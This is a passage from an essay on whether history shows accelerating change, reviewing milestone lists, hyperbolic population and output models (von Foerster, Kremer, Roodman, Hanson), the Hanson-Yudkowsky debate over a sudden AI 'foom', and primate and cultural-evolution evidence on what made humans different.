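But Modis also predicted in 2002 that milestones would become less frequent from then on, and his own list now contradicts this. In Modis (2026), *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, the gaps between successive milestones from the Renaissance to AI are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the latest gap is the shortest. Modis has refitted his curve, and its peak has moved from about 1990 to roughly 2015, if we place it proportionally between the internet and AI. The new curve puts the next milestone around 2050, about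 27 years after AI, and its constants imply a gap of about 35 years after that, so the slowdown is still a forecast.

The forecast also depends on very few events. Modis reports that everything before the Renaissance follows a plain exponential and hardly affects where the curve peaks. That leaves about half a dozen milestones, and he relied heavily on his own judgement to choose them. Most of the original thirteen lists neglected the twentieth century, which is partly why he added his own list. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) quotes his remark that he has probably fitted more S-curves than anyone in history, and argues that his belief in them deserves the same scrutiny as Kurzweil's belief in exponentials.

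Modis adds an argument from physics. A cup of coffee with cream is easy to describe at the start, when the cream sits on top, and at the end, when the mixture is uniform. It is most complex in between, while the cream is swirling. Modis thinks that societies may likewise pass through a peak of complexity as disorder increases. The comparison is loose, because a cup of coffee left alone eventually stops changing, while the Earth receives a constant supply of energy from the Sun. Modis also calls the milestone method a heuristic and says that nobody has a universal way to measure complexity.

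Modis also links the peak to population, noting that the yearly increase in world population peaked about 23 to 25 years before his complexity curve, roughly the time a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing. If people are the source of new ideas, a shrinking increase in their number should eventually mean less novelty. His forecast assumes that people will remain the source, so it is least reliable if machines do the inventing, which is the case that believers in an intelligence explosion care about.

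### Panov, Korotayev and a turning point in the 2020s

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of his own at about the same time as Modis. It has 20 events, beginning with the origin of life and ending with the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, compared the two lists by turning each gap into a rate, in events per year. For a year *t*, the best-fitting curves were

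Modis's list: rate = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*)

Panov's list: rate = 1.886 / (2027 − *t*)

Both curves are hyperbolas that reach infinity at a singular date, and their two dates are within two years of each other. Major shifts came roughly once every thousand years when the singular date was 2,000 years away, and once a century when it was 200 years away.

The curves account for more than 99.8 per cent of the variation in the rates. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the rates differ by a factor of more than ten million, and any curve that gets the rough scale right will account for most of the variation.

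Korotayev does not expect the rate of change to become infinite. Taken literally, the formula for Modis's list gives about one shift as large as the industrial revolution every year by late 2026. He reads the singularity date as a sign that the acceleration must give way to a slowdown, which he thinks began decades ago. He draws an analogy with world population, which stopped following its hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s, half a century before the curve would have reached infinity. But population growth slowed largely because people had fewer children, which does not show that invention must slow in the same way.

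The predicted date of the singularity changes easily with the method and the choice of recent events. Panov's method put it in 2004, while Korotayev got 2027 from the same list. Only the most recent events can fix the date, since moving the date by ten years hardly changes its distance from the first cities or the first stone tools. The last gap on Panov's list runs from the information revolution in 1950 to 1991. Multiplying those 41 years by 1.886 gives 77 years, which added to 1950 gives 2027. If Panov had ended his list with an event in 2001 instead, the same calculation would give 2046.

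*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2024) describes a mechanism that could produce such curves. In the model, new things arise by combining existing ones. A set of *M* elements has about 2^*M* possible combinations, so if a fixed share of them succeeded, each addition would make the next come much sooner. In continuous time, the rate of events rises hyperbolically. In separate steps, which is how real events occur, the rate grows explosively but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

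The equations include no shortage of resources or any other brake, so their singular date in the late 2020s can't show when a slowdown will come or that a leap will happen. Bellina and colleagues also stress how far the date moves with the data. Using population figures up to their own times, Charlemagne would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon would have predicted one 30 years ahead.

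### Do the lists only reflect memory?

Critics of milestone lists suspect that the acceleration in them comes from how people compile them. We know the last few centuries in detail and the distant past only in outline, so people list the transistor and the internet separately but compress thousands of years of toolmaking into one entry. Any list compiled this way would seem to show change accelerating towards its author's own time.

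This could imitate the real curves closely. Suppose someone chooses events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, always halving the distance to the present. The gap after each event is half the time from that event to now, so the rate of events is 2 divided by that time. The person would get this curve whatever had happened in history, and its formula is almost exactly the one for Modis's list, with the singular date moved to the day the list was written.

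Kurzweil replies that fifteen lists, by different authors with different purposes, show the same acceleration. Korotayev, who at first seriously doubted the milestones himself, makes this reply stronger by comparing the lists of Modis and Panov, who did not know of each other's work and shared no sources. Modis used Western publications in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 sources were by Russian scientists. They chose different events for much of the Earth's history, yet their curves nearly coincide.

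Independent authors can correct for one person's odd preferences, but not for a bias they all share, and all of them were looking back from about the year 2000. The agreement between Modis and Panov may even favour the critics, because if two people pick different events and still get the same curve, the curve may depend more on how they spaced the events than on the events themselves. The lists are also not all independent. Modis says that the other twelve influenced his own, and in 2025 he added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which was trained on what people had already written.

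Memory can also make change seem to slow down, because it takes time to see which recent events mattered. In 2020 Modis found no great milestone after 1995, but a few years later he had identified one. So the spacing of remembered events near the present does not prove that history accelerated or that the acceleration has stopped. Quantities such as population and economic output are a better test, because measuring them doesn't require deciding which events were important.

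## Whether population and economic output show one accelerating curve or separate jumps

Population is the easier of the two to trace over thousands of years. In 1960 the engineers Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbola to them:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The formula reaches infinity late in 2026, and the day was given as Friday, 13 November. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, presumes the date was a joke. The fit was good, with a typical error of about 7 per cent.

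They argued that crowding affects people and animals differently. Animals compete for food, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. People can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population may be more productive. In the formula, the growth rate is almost proportional to the number of people, and each doubling takes about half the time left before the date when the population becomes infinite.

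| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For more than thirty years the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994. Within a year or two, it was below the predicted curve.

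The growth rate fell below the formula's rate much earlier, in the 1970s, but population was by then about 12 per cent above the curve, and the curve took two decades to catch up. A total can evidently stay near its old path long after the process that produces it has changed.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer, an economist, explained why population might follow such a curve. In his account, more people produce more ideas, and better technology then supports more people. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large invents twice as much. All of its members can use the results, and an invention takes the same work to make whether ten people use it or ten million. The idea that better technology supports more people comes from Thomas Malthus, who thought that population grows until it reaches the limit of what people can produce.

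Let *p* be population, *A* the level of technology and *Y* output, with a fixed amount of land:

*Y* = *Ap*^α

The exponent α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is therefore *Ap*^(α − 1). Population grows until income falls to the level *m* at which births just replace deaths, so that

*p* = (*A*/*m*)^(1/(1 − α))

Technology grows at the rate *gp*, in proportion to the number of people. By the equation above, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology in percentage terms. If *h* stands for *g*/(1 − α), the two steps combine into

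d*p*/d*t* = *hp*²

This is the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth. From a starting population *p*₀, it reaches infinity at *t* = 1/(*hp*₀).

Kremer tested this on 37 estimates of population and its later growth, starting a million years ago. Each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. Population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 per cent when Kremer gave long periods more weight than short ones. With the fitted slope and the 1990 population of 5.33 billion, the modelled population becomes infinite about 36 years later, in 2026. Both this fit and von Foerster's summarise much of the same history, so the result doesn't independently support von Foerster's date.

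He also considered a rival explanation, similar to Kurzweil's law, in which technology builds on itself regardless of the number of people. To match the population record, technology's growth rate would have to rise about eightfold each time technology doubled. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise nearly that much. This counts against a feedback driven by technology alone, but not against one in which both technology and people matter.

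### Regions cut off by rising seas

World totals can't separate the effect of population from everything else that changed over the same period. Kremer found something closer to an experiment in the separation of several regions around 10,000 BC, when melting ice at the end of the last ice age flooded the land bridges between them. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster.

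By 1500 the regions ranked in technology as he expected. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and elaborate calendars, and then by Australia, whose people hunted and gathered. Tasmania lacked some mainland tools, such as spear-throwers and boomerangs, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it.

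| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

If population had no effect on technology, the chance of these four regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. The model predicts the order of the regions better than their densities. It predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas, and to match the Old World it needs a value of *h* about six times the one from the world data.

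Land area could also matter because a larger landmass has more plants and animals to domesticate and more kinds of climate to farm in. The comparison is good evidence that isolation and small numbers slow technology down, but it can't show that growth is proportional to population. Kremer doesn't expect the rule to hold between countries in contact with each other. He points out that Belgium is rich because it can use technology that other people invented.

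### How falling birth rates broke the loop

In Kremer's simple model, population responds at once to better technology, but real populations can grow only so fast. As technological progress sped up, it eventually outran population growth, and income per person rose. As families grew richer, they had more surviving children up to a point and then fewer, partly because parents' time became more valuable and education more important.

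The loop therefore broke because of its own success rather than a shortage of food or space. New ideas still made people richer, but the extra income no longer increased the population. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that annual population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

Economic output kept accelerating for slightly longer. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of world output since AD 1, based on DeLong's estimates. The first doubling took about 1,000 years, and the next seven took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and the next took 20 years.

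Without the loop, an economy can still grow steadily if the number of researchers rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of their work, which is how computer chips kept improving. This helps explain why growth in living standards has not sped up in rich countries. But Roodman points out that income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, even though population growth there has fallen to a quarter of its former rate. A rising share of people in research may have made up the difference, although that share can't rise forever.

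### Roodman's random histories

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman, then an economist at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined whether economic history fits one curve after allowing for chance. He used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His main series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 prices) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

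His model adapts mathematics that economists use for share prices. Put loosely, it says

growth rate = *sY*^*B* + δ + random shock

Here *Y* is output, *s* sets the strength of the feedback and δ covers steady gains or losses, such as wear and tear. *B* corresponds to *k* − 1 in the earlier equation for the growth of intelligence, so growth speeds up if *B* is above zero. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the first term by about 46 per cent.

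The shocks have lasting effects, because a plague that delays one invention also delays whatever builds on it. When Roodman ran the model repeatedly from 10,000 BC, one simulated economy took off before 3000 BC and others had not done so by AD 5000. Actual historical output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

Roodman hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Starting from 2019, however, the fitted model gave essentially no chance of avoiding infinite output, with a median date of 2047, plus or minus 16 years. Davidson, then Roodman's colleague, states the forecast less extremely in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, as even odds that annual growth reaches 30 per cent by 2043.

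The date depends heavily on the data. Other choices of years gave medians of 2041 and 2060, and population alone gave 2175. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median was 2031, so adding the next nineteen years of data made the date sixteen years later. Roodman does not expect infinite output, since inventions take time to spread and natural resources are limited. In one simulation, economic growth used up those resources and the boom turned into a collapse. He takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the human economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

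He also checked how likely each observation was, given only the earlier data. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's forecasts, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. From 1990 onwards, output was consistently lower than the model predicted. Growth was therefore too fast in the nineteenth century and too slow in recent decades to fit a single random hyperbola. By contrast, AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) found the revolution almost exactly on trend when it plotted output against doubling time, but called its own analysis "very crude".

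Even a clear jump in the data would not prove that a new cause had appeared. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) describes a single growth model in which living standards hardly change for thousands of years and then rise steeply within two centuries. Technology advances and population grows for most of that time, so population data would show a long build-up before what looks like a break in incomes.

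### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson gives more weight to the jumps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes economic history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls growth modes, each far faster than the one before. For the time before there was a human economy, he measures growth by the size of the largest animal brains.

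| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The last row looks odd because Hanson's preferred version allows modes to overlap. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour and largely replaced it, so that change was sharp. Industry and farming helped each other, so the change to industry was gradual. On this view, the world was still partway through that change in 2000, with output doubling about every 15 years. A simpler version adds four exponentials and gives industry the 15-year doubling time, but it needs an extra mode between farming and industry that is hard to interpret.

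Hanson's curves have an average error of less than 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in 2004. This is weaker evidence for his curves than it seems, because both of his versions have eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has about three, so we should expect his to fit better. He did not test whether the better fit justifies the extra complexity.

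Hanson's forecast assumes that the next transition will resemble earlier ones, which shortened the doubling time by factors of about 150 to 240. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by these factors gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The later version, Hanson (2000), gives the new doubling time in days. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson forecast more cautiously that within about a century the economy would change, over five years, to doubling every month or faster.

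There is little evidence for when the next transition would come. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings of output as the farming or hunting era had, the preferred version of the model put the transition in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed when the paper was written. The simpler version gave several dates, including 2032 and 2066.

Growth since then has been slower than Hanson's preferred version predicts. Its constants imply growth of about 5 per cent a year between 2000 and 2020, enough to double output in roughly 13 years, but in Roodman's figures the doubling took 19. Part of the gap may arise because Hanson's data add extra growth in the modern period for better and more varied products. Even so, growth has not moved towards the predicted six-year doubling time. This counts against his estimate for industry more than against the general idea of modes.

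Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may need an economy of a certain size, or that larger economies have more chances to discover one. In either case, growth in the old mode would help bring about the new one, much as in Kremer's feedback, except that the gains arrive in a few large steps. Roodman adds that if the steps kept coming, each faster mode would reach the next threshold sooner, and a series of plain exponentials would look like a singularity.

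### How much the early figures can show

Every curve discussed so far depends on population estimates for periods before censuses. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel (2020) argued that these estimates are too poor to show that growth sped up smoothly before the industrial revolution. He thought Kremer's main regressions showed only that growth had become faster, which was already known. He also cited radiocarbon evidence that suggests farming brought separate bursts of growth in different regions.

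The published estimates support his worry. Kremer's main source gives a population of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, average annual growth rose from 0.037 per cent before AD 1 to 0.061 per cent afterwards. Kremer also lists the demographer John Durand's middle estimates, which are 300 million for AD 1 and 510 million for 1500. With the same starting population, these imply that growth slowed from 0.043 to 0.035 per cent. The choice of estimate for AD 1 can therefore determine whether growth appears to speed up or slow down.

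The studies aren't independent of each other either. Kremer and Roodman both rely on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's population figures, and DeLong (1998), whose series Hanson used, built on Kremer's. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) finds that the economic historian Angus Maddison also drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500. McEvedy and Jones conceded, half-jokingly, that they had sometimes "just pulled numbers out of the sky." Estimates of early output depend on population figures too, because they are largely population multiplied by an assumed income close to subsistence.

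Roodman tested the effect of such errors by raising or lowering his estimates, changing the oldest ones most. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050, so the forecast doesn't depend much on the general level of the ancient figures. But because he moved all the estimates in the same direction, the test doesn't address the possibility that the AD 1 estimate is too low while its neighbours are about right.

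Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong hypothesis, that the growth rate is proportional to output (*B* = 1). Any *B* above zero still implies infinite output in finite time, and Roodman's estimate is about 0.5. Roodman also defended Kremer for checking whether the model's errors looked random, which few others had done. But he accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and said he knew of no simple theory that would produce them.

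Garfinkel is open to patterns other than Hanson's modes. Growth in each era might have surged and then slowed, or it might have been irregular, with a rough upper limit. Of the alternatives to a hyperbola, he finds irregular growth most likely, especially before farming, when climate and human evolution probably explain most changes in population. We can't tell from the data which of these patterns is right, but the data do show that growth rates are vastly higher today than in the ancient world, and no plausible error in the early figures would change that.

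### Machines in place of people

Roodman uses an example to show why growth can accelerate. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4 units. If the economy keeps investing the same share of its output, each input rises from 2 units to 6 in the next generation, and output reaches 36.

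The acceleration occurs only if higher output increases enough of the inputs to production. The standard growth model, which the economist Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, doesn't produce it because the model assumes that labour and technology grow at fixed rates whatever the economy produces. That assumption has become more realistic for labour as birth rates have fallen, because extra income now pays for better schools and laboratories but doesn't increase the population.

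Davidson notes that growth can accelerate when more output leads to more people, even if ideas get harder to find. In 2021 he argued that AI would restore this loop. If machines can do research, a richer economy can build more of them, and they produce more ideas, which raise output again.

Kremer's equations need little change to describe machine workers. The variable *p* becomes the number of machines instead of people, and *m* becomes the cost of building and running one. Firms add machines until another would not pay for itself, so better technology increases their number, just as it once increased the number of people. If machines also do the inventing, their growth rate rises in proportion to their number, which again gives d*p*/d*t* = *hp*².

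Machines would also avoid the limits that broke the original loop. Children take about twenty years to grow up, and higher incomes eventually led parents to have fewer of them. By contrast, once developers have trained an AI system, they can run another copy as soon as they have the computing power, and higher output pays for more chips.

The loop would still have to overcome the growing difficulty of research. Kremer's general version makes progress in technology equal to *gp*^ψ*A*^φ, where ψ measures the effect of more researchers and φ the effect of existing technology. Growth accelerates if

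ψ > (1 − α)(1 − φ)

If twice as many researchers produce twice as much (ψ = 1) and α is two-thirds, growth accelerates only if φ is above −2. At exactly −2, each time technology doubled, the same researchers could add only a quarter as much as before. Growth could therefore accelerate even if research became considerably harder. This assumes that machines can do essentially all the work, and anything they couldn't do might hold back the rest.

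Such a loop could start inside an economy that otherwise looked normal. A commenter on Garfinkel's essay imagines an automated sector that doubles every year or two. When it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later about 10. Hanson found a similar pattern in the past. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. A fast-growing sector isn't enough by itself, since nearly all such sectors slow down when the rest of the economy can't keep up.

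### A new cause for an old trend

If AI restored the loop, people who agreed on the facts could still disagree about whether this was a break from the past. Growth of 30 per cent a year would have no precedent in the past hundred years. If Roodman's curve is right, however, the unusual period is the one since about 1970, when growth stopped accelerating, and AI would end that period. On Hanson's view, a new growth mode would break with the industrial economy but continue a pattern of such breaks.

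Another growth explosion would be driven partly by the same feedback loop as before, in which more minds produce more ideas and more output supports more minds. But for the first time, most of those minds could be machines that people build and copy, and that don't need to raise children. Roodman calls AI the most plausible channel for another explosion, and thinks we could see it as a stage in a process that began with "talkative, toolmaking apes". That description keeps the cause the same by leaving out what kind of mind does the inventing. It is harder to argue that the agents would stay the same, because the loop would work just as well if people contributed nothing to it.

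Restoring the loop would also bring back only the general shape of the old curve. In Kremer's equation, the speed of growth depends on *h*, which reflects how inventive each person is and how quickly extra workers become less useful. Machines would have their own value of *h*, and we can't estimate it from ten thousand years of human history. The new curve could rise much more steeply than Roodman's, or so slowly that it made little difference for decades.

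Roodman's and Hanson's descriptions both allow for a rise in growth, so economists would need to watch the economy through several doublings after the rise began to tell which was better. In Hanson's, a new growth mode would settle at a faster but steady rate, whereas in Roodman's, a restored loop would keep speeding up growth with each doubling of output until it met a limit.

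## Whether larger brains or accumulated culture made humans different

Kremer's growth model assumes that all minds are equally inventive, so it can't explain why humans built steam engines when no number of chimpanzees would have. That difference arose after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six million years ago, and both sides of the argument about AI cite it as a precedent. A machine with a better mind could transform the world again if better brains made the difference, but a single machine would gain much less from its intelligence alone if the cause was knowledge that people shared and built up.

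### The debate of 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008, with a transcript of a live debate from 2011. They disagreed mainly about whether a single AI could suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

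Yudkowsky's evidence was how little evolution had to change the brain to produce humans. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, is about six times as large. A chimpanzee's brain otherwise has almost the same areas as ours, yet chimpanzees contribute nothing to science and almost nothing to the economy.

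Yudkowsky also inferred that better brain design had not brought diminishing returns up to the human level. He noted that *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Homo habilis*, and he assumed that natural selection had stayed roughly constant in strength. Hanson said he could not follow this argument. Its weak point is the assumption of constant strength, which Yudkowsky partly doubted for the last few million years. If selection for intelligence grew stronger over that time, brains could have kept improving at the same pace even though each improvement was harder to find.

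Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have watched evolution but never seen an intelligent creature. One argues that because chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genes with early humans, they should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. The other suggests that a small difference might matter a lot if, for example, learning works like compound interest, so that a slightly better learner ends up far ahead. The dialogue makes a sudden leap easier to imagine, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

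Hanson thought the obvious explanation for what made humans different was that they gained the ability to pass on culture. Language let people collect insights socially instead of waiting for them to appear in the genes. He pointed out that the growth rate rose by similar factors when humans, farming and industry arrived. Farming and industry did not require new brains, so something else can evidently speed up growth by a similar factor. Yudkowsky answered that output is a poor measure of how fast a process finds better designs. He thought farming mattered because it fed perhaps a hundred times as many brains and freed some people to specialise.

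Hanson also used the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968. Engelbart understood very early what computers could do, and he wanted his team to use its tools to build better ones. But the team gained no runaway advantage and broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky found the comparison astonishing because a mouse does not change its user's brain.

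By 2011 the argument had become one about architecture (the basic design of a mind) and content (everything it has learned). Hanson calculated that even twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's power, would multiply it only about a million times, far too little to take over the world. Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough, since the step to humans had apparently needed no more. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reports that the audience favored Yudkowsky's side 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson's 33 to 32 afterward, and says that this probably proves little.

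### What evolution was selecting for

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the precedent in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). *Continuing the takeoffs debate* summarises him as arguing that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for cultural ability all along. Chimpanzees succeed by finding food, mates and allies, and skill at technology hardly helps them. So there may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at building up knowledge, but there was little selection pressure for them.

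Evolution also doesn't select traits for their future usefulness. Passing knowledge to the next generation can help a group enormously while bringing little benefit to the individual who does it. When circumstances changed and the ability to pass on knowledge began to benefit individuals, it could improve quickly because selection had not already been improving it. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful. Christiano therefore expects progress in usefulness to be more gradual. An AI at the "chimpanzee" stage would already be earning money, because its developers would have built it to do so.

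Hanson had similarly argued in the live debate that chimpanzees could do many jobs in our society if they were willing to take instructions, and that their main handicap was that nobody had domesticated them. On this view, their absence from the economy is weaker evidence about their intelligence than Yudkowsky supposed.

Christiano's argument is convincing for abilities that developers measure and customers pay for, but weaker for abilities that neither group thinks to look for. If developers judged models only on single tasks and ignored how well the models built on one another's work over months, the models might be, like chimpanzees, one simple change away from a large gain. Christiano would answer that many competing firms are likely to notice such a gap early, but that is a claim about the AI industry and can't be tested against the history of apes.

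Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also argues that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in what AI systems can do.) An animal learns a great deal in its lifetime, but almost all of it is lost when the animal dies, and its offspring start again from the genes. Culture let humans pass on what they had learned, so learning began to add up over thousands of generations. AI training doesn't have this problem, because developers can save what a model has learned and already train new models on what earlier generations wrote down.

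### Brains without culture, and culture without brains

The strongest experimental evidence comes from Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks required participants to track hidden rewards, compare quantities or choose a suitable tool, and the social tasks required them to copy a solution, follow a gesture or work out what someone was trying to do.

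| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | about 68% correct | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social | about 74% correct | about 36% | about 33% |

At that age a child's brain is already more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's, but this gave the children no overall advantage in reasoning about objects. They did better at learning from other people, the ability that culture requires.

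The primatologist Frans de Waal and colleagues objected that the experimenters were human, so only the children were dealing with their own species. This could exaggerate the social gap, but it can't easily explain the equal scores on physical tasks. The children were also very young. Adults reason about objects far better than any ape, but they have had years of instruction, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from brain growth.

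Chimpanzees can also learn skills from others that they don't invent themselves. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave two groups in a Zambian sanctuary, 66 animals in all, a box that released peanuts to anyone who held open a drawer, put in a ball and closed it. None of them solved it in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned to do it. This suggests that the difference between chimpanzees and humans is partly one of degree.

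An ape raised among people has access to human culture but lacks a human brain. Yudkowsky cited Kanzi, a bonobo he called a chimpanzee, who as an infant picked up symbols that researchers were trying to teach his adoptive mother. Kanzi learned far more human communication than wild apes do, but he never learned to do science.

Humans can also fail badly when they lack the right cultural knowledge. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. Like the local Yandruwandha people, they ate a fern called nardoo, but they apparently did not prepare it in the way that makes it safe. Both men died, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

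It took both large brains and accumulated culture to make humans different, and Henrich thinks each drove the growth of the other. When there was more useful knowledge to learn, a large brain gave more benefit for the large amount of energy it used, and larger brains could in turn hold more knowledge. If he is right, we can't say how much of the difference came from brains and how much from culture.

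Stone tools offer some evidence about whether larger brains or accumulated culture came first. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene*, counted the steps needed to make them. Until about 1.8 million years ago the sequences had two to four steps, and for more than a million years after that they had no more than seven. Around 600,000 years ago some reached 18, well beyond what apes or untrained people manage without inherited knowledge. Brains had already grown a great deal by then. This makes it harder to argue that culture came first, although tools of wood or fibre, which rarely survive, might show otherwise.

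Human brains had reached about their present size long before farming, and the fastest technological change came after farming began. This timing is a difficulty for the view that larger brains made humans different. A larger brain may have been necessary for modern technology, but people had one for a very long time before they built any.

### Lost skills in Tasmania

If culture does much of the work, the number of people who share it should matter. This is the collective-brain hypothesis, which treats a population that exchanges ideas as if it were one large problem-solver. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned it into a model. In each generation everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but with enough learners a few do better by luck or insight. The expected change in skill is

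Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much the results vary. Skill grows only if *N* is above e^(α/β − 0.577). Otherwise it decays until the technique is simple enough for the population to keep. Sustaining a skill takes about 620 learners if α/β is 7, about 4,600 if it is 9, and about 34,000 if it is 11.

Henrich applied this to Tasmania, Kremer's example of an isolated population that lost the skill of making bone tools. Its few thousand people also stopped eating fish about 3,800 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about two dozen kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had many more. The Tasmanians' brains hadn't changed, but in Henrich's account there were too few people to maintain the harder skills.

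Critics of this account think the Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed. For example, seals and land animals may have been a better source of food than fish. A model that fits one island can't rule this out, so other researchers looked for a pattern across many societies.

### Fishing tools in Oceania

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) compared ten island societies as they were before industrial technology reached them. They counted the kinds of tools each society used to fish and gather shellfish, since all ten lived by the sea and faced similar problems.

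| Society | Population | Kinds of tool | Contact with other islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | 13 | low |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | 22 | low |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | 24 | low |
| Yap | 4,791 | 43 | high |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | 33 | high |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | 19 | high |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | 40 | high |
| Manus | 13,000 | 28 | low |
| Tonga | 17,500 | 55 | high |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | 71 | low |

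A line fitted to the logarithms of these figures implies that a society with twice as many people has about a fifth more kinds of tool. Population accounts for roughly 65 per cent of the variation, and about half without Hawaii. Contact also seems to help, since four of the five well-connected societies have more kinds of tool than their population predicts and four of the five isolated ones have fewer.

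Ten societies are a small sample, and better fishing tools might have allowed populations to grow, rather than larger populations producing better tools. The effect is also modest. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five times as many kinds of tool. These figures don't directly test Kremer's model, in which invention is proportional to population, because they measure the tools a society kept, not how fast it invented them.

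Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected the link for most of prehistory. They argued that Henrich's result requires learners to be able to find and copy the best person in the whole population. In many hunter-gatherer societies, children learn mostly from their parents, which weakens or removes the effect of population size. Studies of hunter-gatherers had also found no reliable link between population and toolkits, but the risk of running out of food did predict how elaborate the tools were. The studies that did find a link with population were mainly of food-producing societies.

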